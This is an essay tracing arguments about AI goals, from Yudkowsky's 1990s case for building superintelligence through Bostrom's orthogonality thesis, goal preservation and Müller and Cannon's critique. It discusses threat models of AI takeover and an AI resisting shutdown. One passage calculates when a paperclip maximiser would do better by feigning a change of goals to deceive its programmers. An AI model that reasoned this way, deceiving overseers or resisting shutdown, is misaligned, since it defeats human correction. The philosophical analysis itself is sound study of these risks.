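Yudkowsky did not claim to know what the Powers would be *for*. In December 1998 Alejandro Dubrovsky asked him what chain of logic led him to seek the Singularity, and Yudkowsky (1998) replied with an argument that was supposed to need no values to begin with. (The 2008 essays date it to 1997.) In slightly simpler terms, it goes like this:

1. Start with no final goals at all.
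2. Either every goal has zero value, or at least one goal has a value other than zero. Nobody knows how likely each possibility is.
3. If every goal has zero value, all choices are equally good, so this possibility makes no difference to any choice.
4. So one can always act as if something has value, without having proved that anything does.
5. Humans have no idea what that something is, but a superintelligence could find out, and it would then do what is right.
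6. So creating a superintelligence is worth doing.

He stated two further assumptions. The first was a strong form of moral realism, in which each moral question has a single answer for all minds, likely to be "as strange and alien as quantum physics". The second was that nobody yet knows the answers. He regarded these as the conditions for debating morality rationally, not as part of the argument itself.

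The third and fourth steps are easy to check. Let *p* be the probability that something has value, and let V(A) be how good act A would be in that case. Then

EU(A) = *p* × V(A) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × V(A)

If nothing matters, nothing is lost by acting as though something does, so the difference in expected value between two acts A and B is *p* × (V(A) − V(B)). For any *p* above zero, even 0.001, A is the better act exactly when V(A) is greater than V(B). The argument is valid up to this point.

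The trouble comes at step 5. Suppose that building a superintelligence can turn out in one of three ways. Perhaps nothing has value, so the result scores 0. Perhaps something does and the machine does good, which scores +100. Or something has value and the machine does something else, which scores −100. Not building it scores 0. Here are two people who agree about everything except how likely the machine is to do good:

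| | Value | First person's odds | Second person's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has value | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| The machine does good | +100 | 40% | 10% |
| The machine does something else | −100 | 10% | 40% |
| Expected value of building | | +30 | −30 |
| The same, ignoring the first case | | +60 | −60 |

Both of them can ignore the first case, as Yudkowsky recommended. This doubles the size of each answer, because the remaining odds become 80 to 20 for the first person and 20 to 80 for the second, but the first still favours building and the second still opposes it. Ignoring the case does not establish which of them has the right odds.

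Yudkowsky could have replied that not building scores far below 0, because he feared that humanity would soon wipe itself out with nuclear weapons or nanotechnology. If something has value and waiting scores −50, building is better whenever the machine's chance of doing good is above 25 per cent. That threshold is lower, but the second person's 20 per cent still falls short of it, and judging whether the machine's chance is above it would require some knowledge of how the machine works.

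According to the 2008 reconstruction, Yudkowsky thought he could rule out the third case. He reasoned that anyone who said a superintelligence would wipe out humanity must mean either that this was the right thing to do or that there was no right thing to do. But a person can also mean that it would be wrong and that the machine would do it anyway. Yudkowsky had noticed this possibility by 1998. He told Nick Bostrom on the list that there would be a real problem if the superintelligences turned out not to be bound by morality, but that he saw no way of finding out "short of trying it".

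### Objections from the list

Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, disputed the assumption that nobody knows any moral truths. People may be unsure of the details, Bostrom (1998) wrote, but probably everyone on the list knew that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. If people already know some moral truths, it is no longer clear that they should bring about a Singularity no matter what. For example, he felt fairly sure that they should wait a year if doing so would greatly improve everyone's chance of surviving.

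Yudkowsky replied that he did not know such torture was wrong, only that there was at least a 90 per cent probability that it was not right. He said he would still cheerfully shoot the torturer. On human survival, he argued that if sparing people really was moral, the superintelligences would be bound by the same reasoning, so humans could leave the decision to them.

Bostrom agreed that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to tell good from bad, but doubted that it would necessarily be motivated to do good. Some very intelligent humans are very wicked, and he saw no level of intelligence above which wickedness would become impossible. He wanted designers to give superintelligences strong moral drives and make them place a high value on human survival.

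Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that designers should program an AI to look for correct answers, because any particular values they chose might be badly specified. A machine devoted to human survival might, if given too rigid a definition of "human", keep people alive for billions of years and forbid them even to relieve their own boredom. He thought that making sure the machines were kind to us would be as immoral as torturing children to death.

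The worry about bad definitions is serious and doesn't depend on his view of morality. But a machine that searches for correct answers to moral questions also needs a definition, because someone has to tell it what would count as correct.

Bostrom replied that even if favouring human survival were slightly immoral, people should still do it because they want to survive. He also argued, in terms Yudkowsky might accept, that the universe has enough resources for a few inefficient humans, so sparing them would use relatively little and would avoid a serious moral mistake if human life turned out to have great value.

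The two returned to the subject in February 1999, when Yudkowsky was treating the cancellation argument as a design for an AI. The system would start with no goals. It would note that the "nothing has value" branch cancels out, then act as if there were some goal G whose content it did not yet know. Since thinking about a goal usually helps to achieve it, the system's first task would be to think about G. Yudkowsky called goals that arise this way "Interim" and goals that programmers impose at the start "Arbitrary". He expected any AI that could reflect and learn to form Interim goals, which might then conflict with the Arbitrary ones.

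Bostrom pointed out that if an AI would discover the objective morality and change its values to fit, nobody should mind giving it respect for human rights as a fundamental value in the meantime. If the AI would not do this, that starting value might be all that protected people. Yudkowsky said he could be happy with this proposal as a rational outcome of the debate, but worried that a conflict between the value the AI was given and the morality it discovered might drive it insane.

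A month later, in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Dan Fabulich (1999) pointed out that step 2 omits a possibility. Besides "some goals have value for everyone" and "no goals have value", a goal may have value for one agent and not for another. If an AI breaks Fabulich down for spare parts, the result might be good for the AI and bad for Fabulich, and both would be correct. This possibility does not cancel out, because it gives him a definite reason not to support building the machine.

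Yudkowsky had earlier given Dubrovsky a partial answer. He said that if there is no objective morality, he could do whatever he wanted without being wrong, and he wanted to behave as if there were one. But by the same reasoning, other people, most of whom wanted to live, could also do what they wanted without being wrong.

Yudkowsky writes in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that the same thought began to trouble him in 2000, when he wondered whether some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. He reasoned that if nothing is right, respecting their wishes isn't right either, but that they would still have a motive to oppose his project and support a different one. That conflict might prevent the right thing from happening if there was one after all. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding his new organisation, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine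 Intelligence Research Institute), and who would probably prefer not to die. So he began to design a fallback morality that programmers could write into the machine.

### What compels a mind and what is right

In 2008 Yudkowsky found two confusions underlying the argument. He had thought of utility as a substance that outcomes contain, so that a meaningless life had none of it. But a choice depends only on the differences between outcomes, so the case in which everything scores 100 cancels out just as well as the case in which everything scores 0. The algebra still holds, but one may ignore only the case in which no outcome is better than any other by any standard the chooser cares about. A universe without objective morality is not such a case for someone who wants to go on living.

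His other error was about the meaning of "right". He had thought of "should" as whatever makes a mind do something, so any mind that worked out what it should do would necessarily do it. He had then assumed, without noticing, that a logic able to compel any mind must be what humans mean when they call an act right.

Either of these ideas could apply without the other. Suppose a proof made every mind that understood it want to turn matter into heat. On the young Yudkowsky's assumption, turning matter into heat would then be right. But people who say that cruelty is wrong are not guessing at the contents of such a proof, and if they learned of it, they would have good reason to keep powerful minds from reading it. Conversely, cruelty could be wrong even if learning this would not move some minds.

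So moral realism alone did not imply that a mind would do what it judged right, as his argument required. He had assumed that it would, although Bostrom had explicitly questioned this in 1998.

### The optimisation process

Yudkowsky gave up the view slowly. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* describes how in 2001 he still treated the fallback morality as a contingency plan for the "unlikely event" that life was meaningless. Having a plan made it easier to admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, and then a 20 per cent chance. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which he wrote during this period, leaves open whether a greater-than-human mind would be benevolent or uncaring. But he still wanted to start programming as soon as he had the money.

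He says an idea from a science fiction story he was trying to write finally changed his mind. The story involved a physical effect, with no mind behind it, that forced a certain outcome to happen. If C had to happen, B had to happen first to bring it about, and A before that. He had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which produces things like eyes and wings without planning them. The effect in the story gave him a third example, and he saw that each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He called anything that does this an optimisation process.

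If a valley could look a million different ways in fifty years, and only ten of them include a lake, then a lake is very unlikely unless someone interferes. An engineer who wants a lake can make one almost certain by predicting what each possible dam would do and building one that works. An equally good engineer who wants the valley dry can use the same predictions to make sure no lake forms.

Many AI researchers already defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, but Yudkowsky thought the word "goal" had misled him because it suggests a person who wants something. One can ask whether a person's goals are wise, or expect the person to realise that they were not what someone else intended. This made much less sense to him for a physical process that steers events. He pictured a model that linked possible actions to their outcomes, and a utility function that ranked those outcomes.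 With a different utility function, the same process would steer events towards different outcomes. In 2004 he wrote that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than "superintelligence" for what he hoped to build.

He then re-examined his 1997 design and concluded that, insofar as it was coherent enough to do anything, it would have wiped out the human species and turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. The system he described in February 1999 suggests why. An AI that pursues a goal with unknown content can still tell that energy and computing power would help with almost any goal, so it has reason to collect them. If no argument ever supplies the content, the AI never has a reason to stop collecting them and use them for something.

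This was a different danger from the one he had accepted in the 1990s. The 2008 essays describe his younger self as assuming that AI could not be dangerous, yet the messages put the chance of human survival as low as 10 per cent. He had actually assumed that if the machines killed everyone, it would be for a good reason, whereas he now thought that his own machine would have done so for none.

The idea of an optimisation process does not prove that every possible mind has a separate utility function that designers could swap for another. A Kantian might say that a mind able to understand ethics is not built like that. But Yudkowsky had wanted to reach superintelligence by any method that looked workable, including evolutionary programming and ad hoc rules of thumb. That plan was safe only if every powerful machine it might produce would care about what is right, so one possible design that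 steered the future without caring was enough to show that the plan was unsafe. By 2016 he was stating the reverse of his old view as a premise. In a list of claims that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that AIs are "not automatically nice" and that moral internalism is false. Caplan agreed with the first claim and found the second too full of jargon to judge.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dates his reversal to late 2002. He had argued for going ahead without full knowledge, but now decided he should not build anything until he positively knew it was safe. One reader objected in the comments that making an AI safe would probably take longer than building the first powerful one, so a project that waited for safety was unlikely to finish first. Another replied that there is no point in finishing sooner unless you know your plan leads to a good outcome.

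## 2003 to 2013: the thesis that intelligence and goals are independent

In 1998 Bostrom warned Yudkowsky that a highly intelligent mind might still be wicked. In 2003, soon after Yudkowsky had come to a similar view, Bostrom published what became the standard example. He wrote that it seemed "perfectly possible" to have a superintelligence whose sole goal was to make as many paperclips as it could, and which would resist any attempt to alter that goal.

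Bostrom picked paperclips because the goal is arbitrary. He imagined a well-meaning team giving a machine this goal by accident, through a big mistake in design. In the same passage he described a superintelligence whose top goal is to serve humanity and which has no desire to free itself, and he found nothing implausible in that either. Humans are rarely willing slaves and rarely want paperclips for their own sake, but we can't infer much about a machine from either fact. As in 1998, he wanted designers to give a superintelligence good values, and he thought they should build it as soon as they could do so with great care, because it could help with other dangers.

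The paperclip maximiser is a useful test case because, like the indifferent agent that wanted only proofs, it doesn't need false beliefs or malice to neglect humans.

### The orthogonality thesis

Nine years later Bostrom turned the example into a general claim. Imagine a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, so that each point stands for a possible agent. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less every point on the graph is available. ("Orthogonal" means at right angles.)

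He began by arguing that possible minds vary far more than human minds do. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem about as different as two people can be, yet their brains are nearly identical, and their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. An intelligent alien would differ from both of them much more, but because it had evolved, it would probably still have motives related to food, injury or offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for its own sake.

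This is a good reason not to assume that a machine will share human concerns. It does not show that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, because even an infinite range of possible minds need not include every combination of intelligence and goals.

The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception rules out a superintelligence that neglects humans, because giving human welfare no weight takes up no memory and does not make an agent want to be stupid.

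### Intelligence and richer kinds of rationality

Bostrom stated the thesis in terms of intelligence, by which he meant only skill at prediction and planning. He avoided "rationality" because some philosophers use that word to include having sensible aims. On Parfit's view, for example, a man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays is irrational however well he plans. Bostrom did not say whether Parfit was right, since the thesis required only that such a man might still be highly intelligent.

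The same concession applies to the paperclip maximiser. A follower of Parfit can call it deeply irrational, because paperclips are not worth a single life, and still grant that it is a superintelligence, while a follower of Hume can say that it reasons perfectly but is dangerous. Both would expect it to plan better than any human, without having to call its actions right.

Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at reaching goals, but this definition does not guarantee that the skill could serve any goal. It may be impossible to become superb at planning without also acquiring moral insight, and moral insight may always change what a mind wants. Kindness would then come with planning skill, even though the definition does not mention it.

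### If Hume was wrong about motivation

Hume's view would rule that possibility out, because if beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire, a superintelligence could learn every moral truth and have no motivation to act on them. But many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom described several ways the thesis could be true without it.

- **A stronger desire.** Suppose that believing an act to be wrong always gives an agent some motive to avoid it. An agent with a strong enough desire for paperclips would still do it, as a smoker may be moved by the belief that smoking is foolish and light another cigarette.
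- **No such belief.** Perhaps some beliefs do motivate by themselves, but an agent can be as intelligent as you like without ever forming them.
- **No beliefs or desires at all.** An artificial system might steer events with great skill, yet work so differently from a human mind that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. A theory about how beliefs move people would not apply to it.
- **A missing faculty.** Perhaps there are moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them. An agent could be a perfect planner and lack the faculty that full understanding requires. It would then fall short of being fully rational.

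*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that these arguments are all conditional. Each relies on a claim that would save the thesis if true, but that a critic may not believe. That is fair, but the critic has the harder task. To show that *no* superintelligence could neglect people, a critic has to establish that, in every possible design, sufficient planning skill brings the relevant moral beliefs, these beliefs motivate, and that motive outweighs competing motives. One design for which any of this failed would be enough for Bostrom.

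### What someone who denies the thesis must accept

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong tried to show how much a critic of the thesis that intelligence and goals are independent would have to claim. In a note to an earlier draft, he said he was targeting the instinctive belief that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality and everything will be fine". He would count the paper a success if it made people argue for that belief instead of assuming it.

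Armstrong conceded that the thesis is false if taken literally. No agent can become more intelligent while keeping the goal of being much less efficient, and an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could not function. So he defended a restricted version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not hopelessly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

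The thesis is easy to defend for purely theoretical agents. Computer scientists have defined an ideal agent called AIXI, which chooses actions to maximise whatever reward signal it is given. No real computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong asks us to imagine an agent of that kind trying to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the agent could succeed, then such a machine is possible.

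Now take some goal G, and suppose that no highly intelligent agent could have it. Armstrong lists what follows, including these consequences:

- A designer with goal G and unlimited time, resources and intelligence would fail to build an efficient agent with that goal.
- A human society would also fail, even with a million years to work on it and every motive to succeed.
- A rich society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so.
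- No training and no evolutionary pressure could ever produce a highly efficient agent that pursued G.

People could want to design the agent without liking G. Armstrong imagines a powerful and truthful being that promises people great rewards if they design the agent and destruction if they don't. The being also tells them that nobody will ever switch the agent on. Even people who hated G would then try hard to design it.

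He admits that these consequences all follow from the original denial and illustrate how strong a claim it is, so a determined critic could accept the whole list. The item about societies is the hardest to accept when G is a goal that leaves out other people's welfare, because many societies have pursued wealth or conquest effectively while ignoring what happened to outsiders.

Armstrong also argues that humans could build such agents. He says an AI at the human level could have at least any goal that some human has had, including the goals of saints and serial killers. Designers could extend this range by copying the way people pursue other people's goals for pay or under threat. Some people, for example, have organised the logistics of genocide for a salary. If one part of a program set the task and rewarded or punished the rest, the whole program would pursue that task, whatever it was.

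Armstrong thought the thesis looked most vulnerable when applied to superintelligence, because whatever process produced such a mind might also change its goals. He distinguished two claims a critic might make. Incompleteness is the claim that no human-designed superintelligence could have goals from certain large categories. Convergence is the much stronger claim that all human-designed superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals.

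Convergence sounds plausible when people put it in terms of "rational beings" and "morality", but much less so as a claim that every extremely efficient algorithm would end up doing the same task. Armstrong quotes an online commenter who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Convergence would also have to happen even if a designer with immoral aims used every available trick to stop the machine from developing a conscience.

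His best argument for superintelligence uses an Oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and answers them accurately.

1. Suppose that someone can build a superintelligent Oracle that predicts the consequences of any action.
2. Connect it to an AI of merely human ability that has goal G.
3. That AI asks the Oracle what each possible action would lead to, and takes the one that best achieves G.
4. The combined system acts with superhuman foresight in pursuit of G.

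So anyone who thinks that no superintelligence could pursue G must also think that nobody could build the Oracle, or that it would stop answering accurately once connected to an agent with the wrong goal. A superintelligence with moral aims of its own might indeed mislead a questioner whose aims it disliked, but it would still be able to make the predictions it was hiding. The critic has to explain why a system without those moral aims could never have that ability.

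In a related argument, a committee of human-level AIs supervises a superintelligence and keeps it working towards goal G, but Armstrong concedes that this fails if the superintelligence can trick any such committee. He also says he has not proved the thesis for machines people could actually build, although he thinks his arguments make it more likely. For those machines, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains an agent's goals extremely little.

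### Getting paid for paperclips

Another argument uses ordinary people instead of imaginary super-agents. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page he edited with others, Yudkowsky asks what would happen if an alien credibly offered people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they made. They would get to work. In the version on Arbital, a reference site, they would first need to know how many paperclips a given plan would produce and how to find a plan that produces a lot. These are problems of engineering and logistics, and the dullness of paperclips would not make them especially baffling.

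The next step is to imagine a mind that answers the same questions equally well but acts on the answers without payment, because it wants paperclips. The answers are no harder for it to find. From this Yudkowsky draws a stronger form of the thesis, that an agent that pursues a goal need involve no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve it.

The stronger form matters for whether a paperclip maximiser could be called superintelligent. People working for the alien's money could make paperclips while seeing that paperclips are pointless. If a paperclip maximiser could keep its goal only by failing to notice this, that blind spot might make it worse at other kinds of thinking, and a mind without one might always be cleverer.

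They also differ from a paperclip maximiser in that they are curious, enjoy solving problems, and want the money for ordinary human purposes. Perhaps they would plan less well without these traits. A defender of the thesis can answer that an agent need not love research to do it, as long as it sees that research leads to more paperclips. That seems right for an agent that is already a good planner. But the alien's offer does not show whether a mind could *become* a good planner without curiosity, which is a question about how minds develop.

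The argument from payment does avoid one common criticism. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, another EA Forum post, objects to people who defend the thesis by saying that we can imagine an arbitrarily smart paperclip maximiser. Being able to imagine something does not make it possible, since we can also imagine a mathematician announcing the largest prime number, and there isn't one. The argument from payment starts from something people can already do, which is plan well for an end they do not value in itself.

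Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used a similar argument in 2025. *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replaces the paperclips with tiny titanium cubes. A person who had to sell cubes to feed a family would not quit after realising that cubes are boring, unless another job would also feed the family. Likewise, a machine whose calculations about cubes directly control its actions would keep making cubes even though they are boring. It could get top marks in an ethics exam and still choose its actions by calculating which would lead to the most cubes.

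The supplement also contains a dialogue between two birds, whose species thinks it simply correct for a nest to hold a prime number of stones. One of them is sure that advanced aliens would eventually correct their own nests, since it would take almost no effort. The other replies that correct nests are not on the aliens' list of priorities at all. People often say, similarly, that a superintelligence could look after humanity with a tiny fraction of its resources. That is a good reason for an agent that cares about humans a little, but an agent that gives them no weight gains nothing by using even that fraction.

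### Possible, no harder to build, and likely

People often fail to distinguish three claims about a superintelligence that does not care about humans: that it is possible, that it would be no harder to build than one that cares, and that it is likely. The first two could be true without the third. Engineers could build a car that only drives backwards, and it might cost no more than an ordinary car, but few such cars exist because hardly anyone wants one.

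The orthogonality thesis is only the first of these. Bostrom wrote in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy in practice. The stronger form adds that an uncaring mind need not be more complicated or less efficient than a caring one. It does not settle how hard either mind would be to make, which depends on the method. *Orthogonality* says this explicitly and adds that any given way of growing an AI will make some preferences easier to instil than others.

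Bostrom thought it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi than one with human-like values. This does not follow from the orthogonality thesis. If some goals are easier to build than others, goals and intelligence may well be correlated in practice.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* attributes some of the confusion to the name, because many people read "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated". In a small poll reported there, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or an extremely weak one. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. These numbers are too small to show how common the mistake is. The post points out that Armstrong argued against Convergence, the claim that *all* superintelligences would have one of a few goals. Even if he is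 right, most superintelligences might still turn out friendly.

The post also suggests reasons why they might. Nearly all AI developers want machines whose goals are compatible with human life, so if such machines are not much harder to build, most will be of that kind. Or perhaps a mind cannot model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. The post's author takes no view on how likely any of this is. A supporter of Bostrom could reply that the people who built the paperclip maximiser meant well.

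Some defenders of the superior-judgement argument hold that a superintelligence would choose rightly by definition, so nobody could call its neglect a mistake. They are wrong if even one uncaring superintelligence is possible. Other defenders might concede that one is possible but say that the superintelligence people actually build will choose rightly. The orthogonality thesis does not refute this forecast, which needs evidence about how people build these machines and how the machines turn out.

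Neglect also requires much less than an obsession with paperclips. The agent that wanted proofs in the earlier example gave human welfare a modest weight and still left humanity behind. So even if Incompleteness is true, and no superintelligence could want only paperclips, one could still neglect people if it could have a goal that gives them too little weight.

### Why an agent would keep its goal

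The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist. An uncaring superintelligence might exist and later change its final goal, but goal preservation, the tendency of an agent to keep its final goal, is a reason to expect that it usually wouldn't. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Olle Häggström explains this tendency using a paperclip maximiser that wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal.

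1. To compare the two goals, it needs some standard of what makes a goal better.
2. It has not changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips.
3. It predicts how many paperclips there will be if it keeps its goal, and how many if it starts caring about ecosystems instead.
4. It will nearly always expect more paperclips from keeping its goal, because an agent that cares about ecosystems has no interest in making them.
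5. So it keeps the goal.

In symbols, an agent with utility function U will adopt a new function V only if

E[U | it adopts V] > E[U | it keeps U]

The machine uses U to score both options. The future's score under V matters only where it also affects U. If the machine expects 1,000 tonnes of paperclips from staying as it is and 10 from changing, it stays as it is, even if the change would save every forest on Earth.

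The machine understands the case for ecosystems but keeps its original goal. Bostrom had made the same point in 2003 about a kind agent. A friend who tries to become someone who wants to hurt you is not really your friend, since a true friend also wants to go on caring about you. This mechanism would keep a superintelligence as benevolent or indifferent as it was at the start, so its first goal is extremely important.

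The reasoning applies only to final goals. Bostrom also restricted it to agents with a definite top goal, and doubted that humans have one. People have competing drives that change with their circumstances, and they often do not know what they want most.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found an aim that was worthier by some deeper standard. His answer is correct, but it makes goal preservation partly a matter of definition. It also leaves open whether a real machine would have a fixed goal like the paperclip maximiser's, an open-ended one like that of Lindenfors's machine, or an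 unsettled mixture of goals like a person's.

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because abandoning a goal is not a failure to take the means to a goal one has. Someone who wants to run a marathon but refuses to train is being irrational, but someone who stops training because they no longer want to run it is not. If they are right, a paperclip maximiser that abandoned its goal of making paperclips would not be irrational for doing so.

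Choosing to abandon a goal is harder to excuse than losing it, because the agent still has the goal when it chooses. Their argument also concerns what counts as irrational, not what an agent will do. A machine that always takes the action it expects to produce the most paperclips will not choose to abandon that goal, whether or not doing so would be irrational.

### When an agent would change its goal

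Bostrom gave several cases in which an agent might choose to change its final goals. It might already have the final goal of becoming compassionate. It might drop part of a very complicated goal that takes a lot of storage and hardly ever affects a decision. People sometimes choose to acquire new final goals too. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, even if they don't yet care about that child or even like children.

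The most important cases involve other agents. Häggström imagines that a stronger AI, which wants to preserve ecosystems, captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its goal from its code. The stronger AI orders the captive to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the captive refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the captive obeys, the stronger AI will create and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. Obeying results in more paperclips, so the paperclip maximiser rewrites its goal and then really does care about ecosystems.

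Häggström notes that this depends on how the agent makes decisions. On one controversial theory, an agent should consider how its way of deciding affects the threats others make. An agent that is sure to refuse may never receive such an ultimatum.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, set out three conditions they expect to hold in most cases of this kind: the agent expects changing its goal to leave it better off as judged by the old one, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly see its goal. The third condition matters because a change that nobody can detect will not affect how others behave.

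A promise is the simplest example of how an AI could gain by changing its own goals. An AI offers Alice a reward for doing something. Once she has done it, the AI has no reason to give her the reward, so Alice foresees this and refuses. If the AI visibly changed its goals so that it hated breaking promises, she would agree, and both would gain. Changing goals can also help in bargaining. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or both get nothing, an agent that has made itself detest any share below 80 per cent will probably get $80, unless the other has done the same.

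In the strangest case, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies, so it makes itself hate green paperclips and lets everyone know. The enemies then make green paperclips out of spite, which serves the maximiser's original goal.

A threatened machine might even come to care about people. In a story by Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser fears that its programmers will switch it off. It gives real weight to their wishes, and later to the flourishing of humanity, because this is the best way to keep making paperclips. As a result, it no longer wants to kill everyone by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

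Some invented figures show how fragile this good outcome is. If left alone, the machine would make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips, but its programmers will almost certainly switch it off, so it expects to make only 10. If it truly changes its goals, they will leave it running, and it will make 400 tonnes while also looking after people, so it does better by changing. But if it could pretend to change, and the pretence worked with probability *q*, it would expect to make 1,000*q* tonnes, assuming the programmers switch it off whenever the pretence fails. Pretending would then be better than changing whenever *q* is above 0.4. Miller and colleagues likewise think that an agent would do better by fooling the others if it could, and that the others would therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake.

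An agent that repeatedly agrees to change its goal can also end up with one it would originally have rejected. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each agrees to value both things equally. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and that threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Because they now value both things equally, they judge the extra thumbtacks to be worth the loss of every paperclip, and they accept. The paperclip maximiser has agreed to each change and now hates paperclips. It could have prevented this by making itself unwilling to accept any later change that it would have rejected under its original goal.

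These cases contradict a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, on which almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in *every* environment. They are consistent with the weak version, on which the two can go together in *some* environment. Miller and colleagues expect an AI competing fiercely with equals to give up nearly all of its original goal in order to survive. An AI that faces a few strong rivals would probably change its goal somewhat. One that is by far the most powerful agent would have no such reason to change.

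If a superintelligence could safely neglect humanity, humans could probably do little to affect it. But it might still expect to meet its equals elsewhere in the universe. Miller and colleagues suggest that it could then take into account what those equals would infer about its goals from how it treated life on Earth.

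## 2017 to 2024: whether a superintelligence would see that its goal is bad and change it

Under goal preservation, an agent judges every possible change to its goal by the goal it already has. People don't always think that way. Someone who has spent ten years building a business may decide that the money wasn't worth it and train as a nurse, without first checking whether nursing would make her richer. If people can change their goals this way, it seems odd that a far more intelligent mind would keep making paperclips forever without questioning that goal.

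Some critics conclude that a machine unable to question its goal would not be superintelligent. Others argue that if there are moral truths, a superintelligence would discover and act on them.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, began with what they took to be the standard argument for fearing superintelligence:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
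2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses a risk to humanity's existence.

They thought both premises were true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The conclusion therefore does not follow, just as we can't infer that the Thames lends money from the facts that banks lend money and the Thames has two banks.

They take intelligence in the premise about human control to be general, meaning the human kind and more of it. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains of interest, including thinking about what is worth doing. In the premise about goals, they take intelligence to be instrumental, meaning skill at reaching a goal that the agent does not assess. If the premise about goals is true only of instrumental intelligence, and only general intelligence would put a machine beyond human control, the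 conclusion doesn't follow.

The obvious repair is to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, and Müller and Cannon tried both meanings. If the machine has general intelligence, they argue, it can do what people do, including reflect on its goals. A man brought up to count grains of sand could wonder why he was doing it and stop. They see nothing that would prevent a more intelligent machine from doing the same.

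Müller and Cannon doubt that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could threaten humanity. Programs already play Go better than any human, but they have no information about the world beyond the board. A dangerous program would have to consider its wider situation, which Müller and Cannon call stepping out of a frame. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. An adult playing chess with a small child might lose on purpose so that both enjoy the game. They ask why a machine that can recognize that it can't win once someone has switched it off wouldn't also consider whether winning matters.

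To illustrate this, they imagine AlphaGo+++, a massively improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who fear such a machine suppose that it could have thoughts like these:

- I can win by bribing my opponent, so I will rob a bank to pay her.
- I cannot win if someone turns me off.
- Killing all humans would improve my chances.

Yet they seem to suppose that it could not have thoughts like these:

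- Winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery.
- Stabbing my opponent would hurt her, so other things being equal I should avoid it.
- Some things are more important than my winning at Go.

Müller and Cannon find this line arbitrary. They have a point, because a machine must understand what someone wants and fears to bribe them well. It would be strange if a machine that understood people that well couldn't form the thought that stabbing hurts them.

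Müller and Cannon consider four objections to their argument: that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, that they can but wouldn't, that they would reflect on their goals but never revise them, and that they would revise them but not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon reply that people sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

That is true, but other people think hard about their lives and carry on as before. The human example shows only that a general intelligence can give up a bad goal. To rule out a superintelligence that neglects people, a critic needs the stronger claim that every general intelligence must give up a bad goal. Müller and Cannon did not claim this. When Cannon discussed the article with readers of the forum LessWrong, under the title *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk), the two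 said only that they had not found a sound argument for the risk. They also accept that a highly capable machine with merely instrumental intelligence could do great damage.

### Häggström's reply

Häggström answered them in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since otherwise humans would outdo it at this. He defines a machine's goal as whatever it acts to achieve, so he also rules out a machine that revises its goals and then ignores the new ones.

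He is less sure whether a superintelligence would choose to reflect on its final goals. People seem to do this more than other animals, so a more intelligent mind might do it even more, but he calls this a wild extrapolation and thinks the answer may depend on the design. His main reply is that reflection would rarely lead the machine to change its goals, because it would still judge any new goal by the old one.

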